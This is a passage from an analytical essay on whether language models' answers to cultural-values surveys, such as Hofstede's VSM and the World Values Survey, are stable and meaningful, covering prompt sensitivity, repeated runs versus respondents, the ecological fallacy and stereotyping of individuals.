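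Comparing a country with its own past should be easier still, because subtraction then removes *d* as well as *a*, provided the model's bias towards the country has not changed. Daryani and colleagues tested this by naming the year of each survey in the prompt. In ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced only part of the change, with medians ranging from 45% for Claude to 68% for Qwen. For four countries whose values had hardly changed, the models' answers changed more than the values had.

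Most countries in the sample moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right by moving all of them that way. To test this, Daryani and colleagues shuffled the order of each model's changes between periods and compared the shuffled sequences with the original. Only Gemini's original sequence matched the true timing better than its shuffled ones in every version of the test. When the prompt named no year, the survey that best matched the models' answers was on average 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one. The models seem to have learned roughly where each country stands and which way countries tend to move, but little of each country's own history.

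### Everyday behaviour in 90 societies

Results are much worse for ordinary social norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* asked four models to predict the average rating, from −2.5 to +2.5, that people in a named society would give to each of 150 scenarios. These combined 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, with 10 situations. The survey had 25,422 respondents.

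The first, second and last columns of figures below come from the study. The third is the product of the first two, which approximates *b*.

| Model | Spread between societies, relative to the survey | Correlation with the survey | Approximate b | Average error in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.13 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.10 | −0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.19 |
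| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.16 | −0.44 |

All four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than the respondents did. Hofstede's defence deals with that error, which is mostly a matter of *a*, but not with the other two. The models showed a little under half as much variation between societies as the survey, and most of their variation was unrelated to the real differences. A real difference of one point between two societies would appear, on average, as only 0.10 to 0.16 points. If the distributions are roughly normal, correlations this low mean the models would put about four in ten pairs of societies in the wrong order on a typical scenario.

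Sampling error in the survey explains only a small part of why the correlations are low. Correcting for it, and for variation in the models' repeated answers, raised them to between 0.26 and 0.40. The survey used convenience samples, and about 70% of respondents were students, so the researchers also asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, in case the general prompt had led it to predict the wrong population. The correlation with the students' answers was 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the general prompt. The models also don't compress all numerical differences. Within a society, they spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did.

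Models only slightly newer than these did surprisingly well on the WVS map. Averaging explains some of the gap. Each axis of the map combines about six or seven questions, and errors that differ from question to question partly cancel. If one question had a correlation of 0.27, an average of six questions about the same thing, with independent errors, would have a correlation of about 0.57, which is still well short of 0.93.

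The subject matter probably explains more, because people write a great deal about religion and family norms in different countries and much less about whether one may read a newspaper in a particular situation. The results for individual behaviours fit this explanation, since all four models distinguished societies best on kissing and flirting and poorly on talking and reading a newspaper. Across the 15 behaviours, the models' accuracy correlated at 0.88 with how often respondents chose vulgarity as the main problem. The researchers suggest that writers discuss cultural differences over vulgar behaviour more explicitly, though 15 behaviours are too few to confirm this.

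After the researchers removed each society's average error in level, the models' remaining error was larger for less developed societies. Its correlation with the UN's Human Development Index ranged from −0.52 to −0.77. This looks like the kind of uneven bias that McSweeney suspected in IBM's sample. But less developed societies also tended to have more unusual norms and to distinguish less sharply between scenarios. Adjusting for those two properties removed most, and sometimes all, of the relationship.

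In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12, and made the differences between societies larger. To see whether the larger differences were more accurate, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. The extra variation matched the survey better for two models but not the other two.

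Algeria and Saudi Arabia provided a cleaner comparison. Respondents in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation could not explain a difference between their answers. A model's bias in Arabic should also have cancelled out when the researchers compared its predictions for the two countries. None of the four models reproduced the difference the survey had found, in Arabic or in English.

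## Whether survey answers from a model are stable enough to score

A model's answers can be used to compare countries only if they stay much the same when the questions are presented slightly differently. McSweeney had a related doubt about IBM's employees, who may have answered with their managers in mind. But employees who adjusted their answers still had views, and Hofstede could compare two survey rounds. It is less clear that a language model has lasting views for its answers to express.

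### Changing how the options look

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They thought that studies of models' cultural leanings usually make three assumptions:

- Stability: a model's leaning stays the same when a researcher changes the form of a question but not its meaning.
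- Extrapolability: a model that resembles a culture on a few issues also resembles it on others.
- Steerability: a prompt can make a model answer as people from a particular culture do.

One study tested stability using 180 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys, with human answers from 15 countries. It varied the order of the four options (most to least or least to most) and whether the model had to reply with an option's number or its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. The format changes significantly affected all five models and often moved their answers by more than that.

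A shift of 0.114 is about a third of the gap between adjacent options on a four-option question. On the VSM's five-point scale it would be 0.46 points, which would move a score by 16 points if it affected only one question with a weight of 35. If it affected every question equally, the score would not change, because each VSM formula subtracts as much as it adds. A model's bias toward low numbers can therefore distort a score only if the bias is stronger on some questions than on others.

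This is good evidence against reading much into a default profile. It is weaker evidence against comparing countries, because the questions named no country, and reordering the options might shift a model's answers for France and Japan equally. Khan and colleagues also did not test the same changes on people, and survey researchers have long known that the design of a scale affects people's answers.

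Subtraction might not be enough. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models on different mixtures of opinion texts and measured how agreement with survey statements differed between versions of the same model. Listing the options in reverse, but still numbering them from 1 upwards, usually reversed the sign of the difference. Perhaps training had made the models more likely to choose a particular number, whichever option it labelled.

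Khan and colleagues also looked for preferences in models' choices. GPT-4o rewrote cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting pairs, such as an individualist and a collectivist version of the same letter. There were 100 pairs for each of Hofstede's six dimensions. The models then rated the letters under varying conditions. The table gives the smallest and largest effects on the ratings.

| What changed | Smallest effect | Largest effect |
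|---|---|---|
| Comparing two letters or rating each separately | 0.025 (power distance) | 0.168 (indulgence) |
| Four, five or six rating options | 0.031 (masculinity) | 0.088 (indulgence) |
| Answering as a hiring manager, applicant or career coach | 0.064 (indulgence) | 0.367 (long-term orientation) |
| Giving reasons before the rating | 0.015 (power distance) | 0.770 (long-term orientation) |

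The first and last rows use a different measure of effect from the middle two, so only large differences between rows are meaningful. Khan and colleagues treat all four changes as superficial, which seems too strong. A hiring manager and an applicant could reasonably favour different letters, and a model might judge better if it has to reason first. Changing the number of rating options is the most clearly superficial of the four, and it had small effects.

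However, a model's answers can depend heavily on whether the scale has a middle option. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, based on forced choices between two outcomes. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people from 11 countries. It again favoured some countries when given four options with no neutral one, but when they added a fifth option, "no preference", it chose that every time.

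A neutral option can hide a slight preference as easily as a forced choice can exaggerate it, so the second result isn't obviously more accurate. On the VSM's five-point scales, a model that always chose the middle option would score exactly the constant on every dimension for every country, which would look like the bunching that Sukiennik and colleagues found.

### Grouping and imitating countries

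To test extrapolability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer the VSM as people from 65 countries, with each model taking 13. They clustered the countries by their scores on some of the dimensions, then by their scores on all six, and used the adjusted Rand index to measure how well the two groupings agreed. The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. Agreement was close to chance with few dimensions and rose above 0.8 with most of them.

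Hofstede's published human scores behaved in much the same way, so this is not a fault of the models. Hofstede wanted his dimensions to be independent, and if they are, a country's score on one should reveal little about its score on another. The test still supports a warning that a model that matches Japan on individualism may not match it on any other dimension. In the same test, the dimension that did most to hold the countries' clusters together was indulgence in the human data but uncertainty avoidance in the models' answers.

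To test steerability, Khan and colleagues told the models to answer the 180 opinion questions as a typical person from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and a country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. The ratio fell to 1.94 after software optimised the prompt using half of the questions. By this measure, the answers of people from another country would usually be closer to Nigerian opinion than those of a model told to answer as a Nigerian.

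The ratio of 6.14 is hard to believe. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114 on a typical question, two countries typically differ by about 0.16. Multiplying that by 6.14 gives 0.99, so on nearly every question the model's answer would have to be at one end of the scale and the country's average at the other. Perhaps the researchers calculated the two figures in ways that are not comparable. The ratio of 1.94 implies a difference of 0.31, or roughly one answer option, which is much more plausible.

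Even the lower ratio may not apply to current models. Daryani and colleagues got far better results from newer ones, though they had the models predict a population's answers, which makes it easier to match an average than answering as one person does.

### Newer models and other wordings

The concern about stability has more support. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. They used 30 wordings of the instructions, which differed in tone (neutral, friendly or combative) and in how they described the respondent. In 49 of 117 pairings of model and question, the model's answers varied more across wordings and repeated runs than average answers varied between models.

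Some models were much steadier than others. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between actual countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.11. GPT-4o failed the test on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o mini on two. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on only one, but its answer on how justifiable homosexuality is differed from the original under 25 of the 29 other wordings. Most of these changes must have been modest, since the standard deviation was 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

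The test is harsh in two ways. It applies to a single answer, whereas averaging over 30 wordings could reduce the noise from wording by a factor of about 5. It also depends on which models are compared. If they all held nearly the same position, even a fairly steady model would fail.

Despite all this, the models still leaned Western overall. Ten of the twelve answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were in its self-expressive half when the tone was neutral. Nguyen and Ahmad's results therefore support a rough statement about where models lie as a group much better than a precise position for any one of them.

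Of the other two models, Llama 3.1-8B refused to answer questions about homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused to answer about national pride. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can raise the ratio of noise to differences between models. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead of how important God is, the typical ratio for that question was 1.45, compared with 0.95 for the original wording. Luther and Brown also reworded the VSM to get answers, which could have had a similar effect.

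More fundamentally, a model may respond to the form of a questionnaire more than to its content. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites a study in which Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include pairs of opposites, such as being talkative and being quiet. People who agree with one tend to disagree with the other, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 in the study. For models, the correlations were between +0.61 and +0.81, so a model that agreed with one statement tended to agree with its opposite.

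Meyer and colleagues attributed 81–90% of the variation in models' answers to this kind of response bias, compared with 9–16% for people. The VSM's subtractions should remove much of this bias, but the scores would then reflect only a small part of the original variation.

### Why fifty runs are not fifty respondents

Luther and Brown chose 50 runs because Hofstede recommended 50 respondents per country. In their companion study they used 20, his minimum, and noted that earlier studies of models had used fewer. They also counted their eight models and seven prompts as 56 populations, "far surpassing" his recommended minimum of ten.

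These minimums only make sense for people. Fifty employees of IBM Pakistan have different families, schools and bosses, so their average is evidence about the group they came from. Fifty runs of a model are more like one employee filling in the form fifty times. The repeated answers can show how consistent that employee is, but they add no information about anyone else.

Repetition does reduce one kind of error, the randomness in the model's choice of words. It does nothing about the error from having chosen one wording of the prompt out of many that would have been just as reasonable. Suppose that a model's power distance score varies with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs and 12 points between wordings (both numbers are invented). With *k* wordings and *n* runs of each, the standard error is

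√(12²/*k* + 10²/(*k* × *n*))

| Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15.6 points |
| 1 | 20 | 12.2 points |
| 1 | 50 | 12.1 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 12.0 points |
| 20 | 1 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 1 | 2.2 points |

Increasing the number of runs from 20 to 50 adds almost nothing, and one run of each of 20 wordings is far better than a thousand runs of one wording. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using models as raters, makes the same point in general terms. Agreement between runs supports conclusions only about the prompt and model used.

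Researchers have measured how little repetition adds. Didenko and colleagues ran each of 225 short scenarios 30 or 50 times, collecting between 6,338 and 11,200 answers per model. At temperature 0, a model nearly always gave the same answer to the same scenario. The usual formula for the effective number of independent answers is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between repeated answers to the same scenario. With their median *ρ* of 0.985, 50 repeats are worth 1.01 independent answers. A model's thousands of answers were typically worth about 227, or roughly one per scenario.

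A higher temperature makes the runs differ more, but they still can't be counted as separate respondents. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports values of *ρ* between 0.59 and 0.95 on a programming benchmark. Even at 0.59, unlimited runs would be equivalent to only 1.7 independent answers per problem. Values questionnaires may have a different *ρ*, but the ceiling of 1/*ρ* still applies.

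Temperature also lets the researcher decide how much the "respondents" disagree. Hofstede could not choose how varied Pakistani employees' opinions were. Fifty runs of a model can have a standard error near zero at a low temperature and a large one at a high temperature. Luther and Brown used the maximum temperature, but there is no reason to expect the randomness this adds to match the amount of disagreement in any country.

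Their two studies also show that adding runs does little to prevent inconsistent scores. Both questioned DeepSeek-V3 in English without naming a country. Its distance from the American scores rose from 68.5 with 20 runs to 97.1 with 50, while DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 76.25 to 52.13. Because the two studies used different scoring constants, it is unclear how much of these differences comes from the models' answers, and more runs would not resolve this.

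*Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) used a better design, with 60 rows of data from ten models and six prompts. The rows reflect differences between models and prompts as well as random word choice. But they are not equivalent to responses from 60 people, and even the ten models are probably not independent observations, because they were trained on much the same web pages.

### Averaging over formats

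If wording and order cause much of the instability, averaging over different wordings and orders should reduce it, as the last rows of the calculation suggest. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) supports this for wordings that measure the same thing, but points out that such averaging cannot remove the effects of choosing a particular model, temperature or scoring method.

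The best evidence that something steady lies beneath the noise comes from Didenko and colleagues. Their scenarios offered a choice between two acceptable courses of action, one more obedient and one more emancipative, or one more religious and one more secular. They gave the scenarios to 20 models, varied the theme and the model's role, and repeated the test with 11 of the models in Russian and at another temperature. They then checked whether the models kept the same order:

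| What changed | Correlation between rankings, obedient–emancipative | Correlation between rankings, sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Language | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Theme | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Role | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The correlations for theme and role could not have reached 1, because each theme or role had its own scenarios. For role, the highest correlation one could expect was about 0.80 on the first scale and 0.56 on the second. All the rankings agreed better than chance, even though the share of emancipative or secular choices shifted a lot. Models chose those options 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour and 57% when acting for a user.

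The models' ranking was most stable at the extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both scales, but a smaller model, T-lite, ranged from 4th to 19th on the obedient–emancipative scale.

Some of this stability may be an artefact of option order. Didenko and colleagues kept the order of the two options fixed, and the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios whose options they could classify automatically. A model that tended to choose the second option would therefore score high in every role, theme and language. An earlier pilot found no substantial effect of order, but no record of its size or results survives. The study ranked models rather than countries, so it does not show that a single model would keep countries in the same order.

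Averaging can also produce a steady score from a model whose answers reflect no view. If a model always picks the first of five options, it answers 1 when the list starts at 1 and 5 when the list is reversed, which averages to a moderate-looking 3. This may describe some real models. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of 43 models by Dominguez-Olmedo and others, which found that answers looked increasingly like random choices after adjustment for the order and labels of the options. Researchers who average over formats should therefore also report how often the answer changed when the order did.

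### Free text and observed choices

Fixed options may be the problem, since people seldom ask a chatbot to pick a number from 1 to 5. In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) took 281 statements from the debate site Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". They had two American models (GPT-4.1 and Llama 3) and two Chinese ones (DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5) write arguments for and against each statement, then agree or disagree. Only the final verdict counted towards the score, so the method is a compromise between free text and a questionnaire.

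Where the American and Chinese pairs of models disagreed, their differences resembled those between American and Chinese people on all six of Hofstede's dimensions. For example, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, an answer that counts as low power distance, and the Chinese models tended to disagree. Changing the prompt's language made few significant differences. Negru and colleagues conclude that models reflect the values of the countries where their developers are based.

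Their figures for all the statements support this much less well. The table compares the American models in English with the Chinese models in Chinese, on a scale from −2 to +2:

| Dimension | Gap between American and Chinese averages | Gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Individualism | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Masculinity | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.01 | 0.74 |
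| Long-term orientation | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Indulgence | 0.14 | 0.36 |

On every dimension, the two American models differ more from each other than the American average does from the Chinese average. With two models per country, a national difference this small could easily be due to which models the researchers chose. The scoring is also partly circular, because the same four models were also used to label which dimension each statement measured and in which direction. Four human annotators checked a sample of 56 statements and confirmed about 95% of the links to a dimension, but they often disagreed with one another about the scores.

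A model's free-text responses can also bear little relation to its questionnaire answers. Didenko and colleagues cite a benchmark called STONIC that compared each model's answers to a 40-item values questionnaire with its free-text responses to situations. The typical correlation within a model was 0.04. If a model has general values, at least one of the two methods must be missing them.

Observing a model's choices would avoid relying on its descriptions of itself. But in Khan and colleagues' hiring test, the choices also depended on the role and on whether the model had to give reasons. In a donation task that Didenko and colleagues cite, the correlation between the values models expressed and what they did was below 0.3, which means that stated values accounted for less than 9% of the variation in donations.

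## From a country's average to a person

Even an accurate country score may be a poor guide to any one citizen. Hofstede built his dimensions from country averages, and a pattern among averages can be weaker, absent or reversed among individuals. Inferring the individual pattern from the country pattern is called the ecological fallacy.

The best-known demonstration is from 1950, when the sociologist W. S. Robinson compared illiteracy with foreign birth in the United States. As McSweeney recounts in *Fashion Founded on a Flaw*, the correlation across individuals was +0.12, so immigrants were slightly more likely to be illiterate than people born there. But across states it was −0.53, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy.

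Both figures can be right if immigrants mostly settled in states where the native-born were unusually literate. Here are two invented states of equal size:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Born abroad | 20% | 2% |
| Illiteracy among people born abroad | 8% | 16% |
| Illiteracy among people born in the country | 2% | 10% |
| Illiteracy overall | 3.2% | 10.1% |

Immigrants are more often illiterate in each state and in the two combined (8.7% against 6.4%). But the state with ten times as many immigrants has less than a third of the illiteracy. Someone who knew only the first and last rows would probably draw the wrong conclusion about immigrants.

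Grouping people can also make a real relationship look stronger than it is. Brewer and Venaik (2014), in *The Ecological Fallacy in National Culture Research*, cite Robinson's finding that being Black and being illiterate correlated at 0.95 across nine regions, 0.77 across states and 0.20 across individuals. Hofstede's evidence that individualism rises with income compares countries, so it does not show that a rich Peruvian is more individualist than a poor one.

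### Giving a person the country's score

McSweeney distinguishes two errors, using terms from the psychologists Fons van de Vijver and Ype Poortinga. A level error gives a person the group's score, as when someone assumes that a Japanese colleague is collectivist because Japan is. A structure error uses a concept at a level where it does not apply. McSweeney's example is a hung jury, which is indecisive because its members have firmly decided on different verdicts. The jury's indecision consists in the disagreement among its members, so a single juror cannot have it to any degree.

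Hofstede's dimensions are open to both errors. His own figures, which Brewer and Venaik reproduce, show how differently the questions behind two of them behaved among employees and among countries:

| Pair of questions | Correlation across individuals | Correlation across 53 countries |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty avoidance** | | |
| Keeping to rules, and staying with the employer | 0.14 | 0.58 |
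| Keeping to rules, and stress | 0.00 | 0.46 |
| Staying with the employer, and stress | −0.11 | 0.44 |
| **Power distance** | | |
| Employees not afraid, and an autocratic or persuasive boss | −0.05 | −0.44 |
| Employees not afraid, and a preference for a consultative boss | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| An autocratic or persuasive boss, and a preference for a consultative one | 0.07 | −0.53 |

Countries whose employees were more stressed also tended to have employees who were stricter about rules, but a stressed employee was no stricter about rules than a relaxed colleague in the same occupation. So these questions do not identify a type of person who avoids uncertainty. Brewer and Venaik (2012), in *On the misuse of national culture dimensions*, had already concluded that the dimensions "do not exist at the individual level".

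Marieke de Mooij, who applies Hofstede's model to marketing, replied to Brewer and Venaik in *On the misuse and misinterpretation of dimensions of national culture* (2013). She accepted that country scores cannot predict what a particular person will do, but thought it fair to use them to describe what is more common in a country. In her example, a country that scores high on uncertainty avoidance has more people who like rules, more who want a stable job and more who are stressed, though "these are not the same individuals".

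Venaik and Brewer, in *Critical Issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE National Culture Models*, replied with an invented country of fifteen people. Five of them score 7 for liking rules, 4 for wanting a stable job and 1 for stress. The other ten have the same three numbers in a different order, so everyone is high on one question and low on another. In a second country slightly fewer people have each high score, and in a third slightly more. The averages for the three questions are then perfectly correlated across the countries, even though people's answers are negatively correlated within each one. They conclude that combining these answers into a score for a person is as meaningless as adding up their age, height and income.

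Hofstede's formulas only multiply averages by fixed weights and add them up, so applying the same formula to each respondent and averaging the results would give exactly the country's score. A person from a higher-scoring country can therefore be expected to have a higher score. But the score loses its clear meaning when it describes one person, because the same score could come from stress, strictness about rules or attachment to an employer.

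De Mooij's version also has exceptions. One of Venaik and Brewer's invented countries has a higher uncertainty avoidance score than another but fewer people who like rules. The correlations in the table suggest that, on any single question, about one pair of real countries in five would be in the opposite order to their scores, if the three averages have equal weight and are roughly normally distributed. A country's score is usually a fair guide to how common an attitude is there, but the average answer to the question about that attitude is a better one.

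### Hofstede's warnings and his own practice

Hofstede warned against the fallacy. He wrote in 2001 that "cultures are not king-size individuals", and in 2011 he and Minkov called the dimensions "meaningless as descriptors of individuals". Brewer and Venaik argue that he committed the fallacy himself. He defined uncertainty avoidance by how far "the members of a culture feel threatened" by unknown situations, and the back cover of a 2005 book he wrote with his son promised to reveal the rules by which people in different cultures think, feel and act.

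Some of their examples are stronger than others. Hofstede wrote that where power distance is large, children are expected to obey their parents. This describes a norm, which a society can have without any particular child being obedient. His definition of uncertainty avoidance is harder to defend, because only individual people can feel threatened. Reading it as a statement about the average person does not help much, since stress and strictness about rules were unrelated among Hofstede's own respondents.

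Other researchers were less careful, and Brewer and Venaik illustrated the error with a recent article from each of five leading business journals. In one, from 1996, Chee Chow and colleagues reasoned that because Japan scores higher than the United States on uncertainty avoidance, Japanese managers would rely more on procedures. That may be true, but the country score is not evidence about managers' attitudes. They did cite separate research showing that Americans as individuals are more individualistic than Japanese people, which is the sort of evidence the other claims needed.

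McSweeney also accuses many users of the scores of what he calls the "ecological mono-deterministic fallacy", which is treating national culture as the cause, and the only cause, of what individuals do. A values questionnaire cannot support this, because it contains no observations of behaviour. He repeats a story about the chairman of DaimlerChrysler, who decided against appointing a Japanese manager to run a plant in India because "Shinto culture" and "Hindu culture" supposedly did not go together. The candidate was a Buddhist with an American MBA, and most of the plant's workers were Muslims.

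The accusation fits some of what Hofstede wrote, such as his description of culture as mental "programming", but not his 2002 reply, which allowed for economic and political explanations. Brewer and Venaik's objection is more damaging because it holds even if nobody makes a claim about causes.

### How much nationality explains

The size of a level error depends on how much people within a country differ from one another. McSweeney quotes Hofstede's figure that nationality accounted for 4.2% of the total variance in his respondents' answers. The other 95.8% came from differences among employees of the same nationality. Barry Gerhart and Meiyu Fang recalculated nationality's share from Hofstede's data in 2005 and put it at roughly 2% to 4%.

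McSweeney also cites a figure of 1.2% for individualism from *Rethinking Individualism and Collectivism*, by Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier. Their meta-analyses combined 83 studies. Over 80% of these were of undergraduates, who may be more alike across countries than other people are. They found that Chinese participants were much less individualist and more collectivist than European Americans. But European Americans were no more individualist than African Americans or Latinos, and no less collectivist than Japanese people or Koreans.

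A share of 4.2% is small, but how small is easier to see by guessing people's answers. Take a question on which the answers of people from all countries together have a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knows nothing about a person should guess the overall average, and will typically be wrong by about 1 point. Someone who knows the person's country can guess that country's average instead, and the typical error falls to

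√(1 − 0.042) ≈ 0.98

Knowing the country therefore makes the guess about 2% more accurate.

Comparing two people gives a similar impression. The standard deviation between country averages is √0.042, or about 0.20, and the standard deviation within each country is 0.98. If two countries' averages are 0.41 points apart, the gap is fairly large, at two between-country standard deviations. The difference between two people, one from each country, varies with a standard deviation of 0.98 × √2, or 1.38. If the answers are normally distributed, the person from the higher-scoring country has the higher score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

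| Share of variance due to country | Reduction in the typical error of a guess | Chance that the person from the higher country scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 0.6% | 56% |
| 4.2% | 2.1% | 62% |
| 8% | 4% | 66% |

The third row allows for the possibility, which favours Hofstede, that 4.2% describes answers to single questions. If so, nationality would explain more of the variance in a score that combines several questions. Country averages rise and fall together across the questions, so differences between countries add up in the combined score, while differences between individuals partly cancel. With three questions that correlate at 0.5 across countries and not at all across individuals, roughly as in the uncertainty avoidance data, nationality's share rises to about 8%. Careless answers and passing moods also count as differences within a country, so nationality probably explains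 more of people's settled views than of their answers on one day. But neither correction is likely to make a country's score a good description of a person.

The difference between the countries can still be measured reliably. If researchers question 50 people in each of the two countries, the average in the higher-scoring country comes out higher about 98% of the time, even when nationality explains only 4.2% of the variance. Averaging removes most of the differences between individuals and leaves the difference between countries. Hofstede could therefore be right about how two countries differ even if his scores were almost useless for telling two of their citizens apart.

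Country averages are also more useful for predicting other averages than for predicting individuals. Gerhart (2008), in *How Much Does National Culture Constrain Organizational Culture?*, reanalysed the GLOBE study, a later survey of middle managers in 951 organisations from 62 countries. Country explained 23% of the variance between organisations in their typical practices. This is several times the share it explains in individuals' values, though the GLOBE managers described their organisations rather than themselves. National culture, as GLOBE measured it, accounted for only about a quarter of the country effect, or 6% of the total variance. Countries also differ in their laws, labour markets and much else.

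Gerhart warns against dismissing a share of variance as small as 6%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.24, similar to that between some hiring tests and later job performance. Nationality's 4.2% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.20. A company that hires hundreds of people can benefit from such a test because its small advantage accumulates over many decisions, though the test will still be wrong about many applicants. A country score may likewise help someone planning a pension scheme for a large workforce, but it will be of little use to a manager about to meet one new colleague.

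### The average as a best guess

Despite these figures, the country's average is the best guess about a person when nothing else is known, because it gives the smallest expected squared error. But it is a mistake to hold that guess with more confidence than a 2% improvement justifies.

The reply also applies less often than it seems to, because we usually know more about a person than their nationality. Anything that correlates with the answer at more than about 0.20 is a better basis for a guess. The highest correlation across individuals among Hofstede's three uncertainty avoidance questions was only 0.14, so nationality was probably a better guide to an employee's answer than the same employee's other two answers, though asking the employee directly would be better than either.

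The French average is the best guess for each of a thousand French people, but if we guess it for all of them, we describe a country in which nobody disagrees. Guesses drawn at random from actual French answers would vary as much as French people do, but their typical error would be about 41% larger. Without more information about the individuals, no method can both make the most accurate guess for each person and reproduce the variety of the population.

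The same choice arises whenever a prompt describes someone to a language model by nationality, age or occupation. Hofstede could calculate the 4.2% because the IBM data contained the individual questionnaires, and repeated runs of a model are no substitute for those.

### Seven models and a thousand respondents

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models adapt to individuals or only to the groups they belong to. The study used 55 WVS questions and 1,000 real respondents to the survey. Seven models answered the questions first with no information about the respondent, then with a profile giving their age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status.

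They measured accuracy as the correlation between a person's 55 answers and the model's, averaged over all 1,000 people. To measure the pull towards the group, they grouped people by traits such as age or level of education and used the median answer to each question as the group's centre. They then counted how often the model's answers were closer to that centre than the person's own. Answers from another member of the same group are closer to the centre than the person's own about 50% of the time.

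| Model | Accuracy with no profile | Accuracy with a profile | Closer to the group's centre, with a profile | Closer to the group's centre, with a dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
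| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles made five of the seven models more accurate. For more than half of the people, each of those five also gave answers closer to the group's centre than the person's own answers were. GPT-5.1 did so for 80.8% of people, but its accuracy rose by only 0.029, because it already reached 0.584 when it gave every respondent the same answers. People all over the world agree on some of the questions, so a model can be fairly accurate without any information about the person it is describing.

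A high rate could come from a model that gives similar middling answers whatever the profile. To check this, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For the five models that profiles had improved, the real groups produced significantly higher rates than the shuffled ones on all six characteristics. Group membership therefore affected these models' answers, though the test does not show that it accounts for most of the 80.8%.

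Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models replace individuals with group stereotypes. Their measure cannot establish this, because a model that was given only six facts about each person and predicted as accurately as possible would also place nearly everyone close to the group's centre, and its rate would approach 100%. Picking a random member of the group would produce the 50% baseline, but the predictions would be less accurate. A rate below 50% doesn't show that a model captures individual differences either. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest rate because its answers were further from the centre than people's own answers usually were, and it was also the least accurate model when given a profile.

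Other figures in the study are better evidence of stereotyping. Within groups, GPT-5.1's answers varied only 55% as much as people's did, which a cautious forecast could explain. GPT-5.1 kept the differences between groups close to their real size (95%), but five of the other models did not, and four of those exaggerated them. In Qwen2.5 72B's answers, the differences between groups were 46% larger than in the survey. Caution cannot explain this, because a good forecast would not make groups differ more than they really do.

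In the earlier example of two countries, the person from the higher-scoring country scored higher than the person from the other 62% of the time. If a model changed the differences between and within countries as GPT-5.1 changed those between and within groups, that figure would rise to about 69%. With Qwen2.5 72B's changes, it would rise to about 78%. Someone who learned about the two countries from such a model would think nationality predicts a person's score much better than it does.

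The study's profiles gave only a continent, so it did not test nationality. "Europe" covers both Sweden and Serbia, so naming the country might have improved accuracy more. It might also have produced stronger stereotypes, since training data contains far more generalisations about the Japanese than about 57-year-old clerical workers.

### When the model reads a conversation

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with a conversation in which the person asked for advice about a career or an investment. The share of people whom the models placed closer to the group's centre fell for all seven models, including by 48 percentage points for GPT-5.1, and it fell below the 50% baseline for five of them. They suggest that a short list of labels evokes a stereotype, while a conversation mixes the same facts with details about the individual.

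But GPT-5 had invented those details when it wrote the person's side of the conversations from their demographic profile, without using their answers to the WVS. The models' more varied answers therefore could not have reflected anything about the respondent's values beyond what the profile already implied. GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell, from 0.613 with a profile to 0.539 with a career conversation and 0.574 with one about investments, so its answers had moved away from the group's centre without getting closer to the person.

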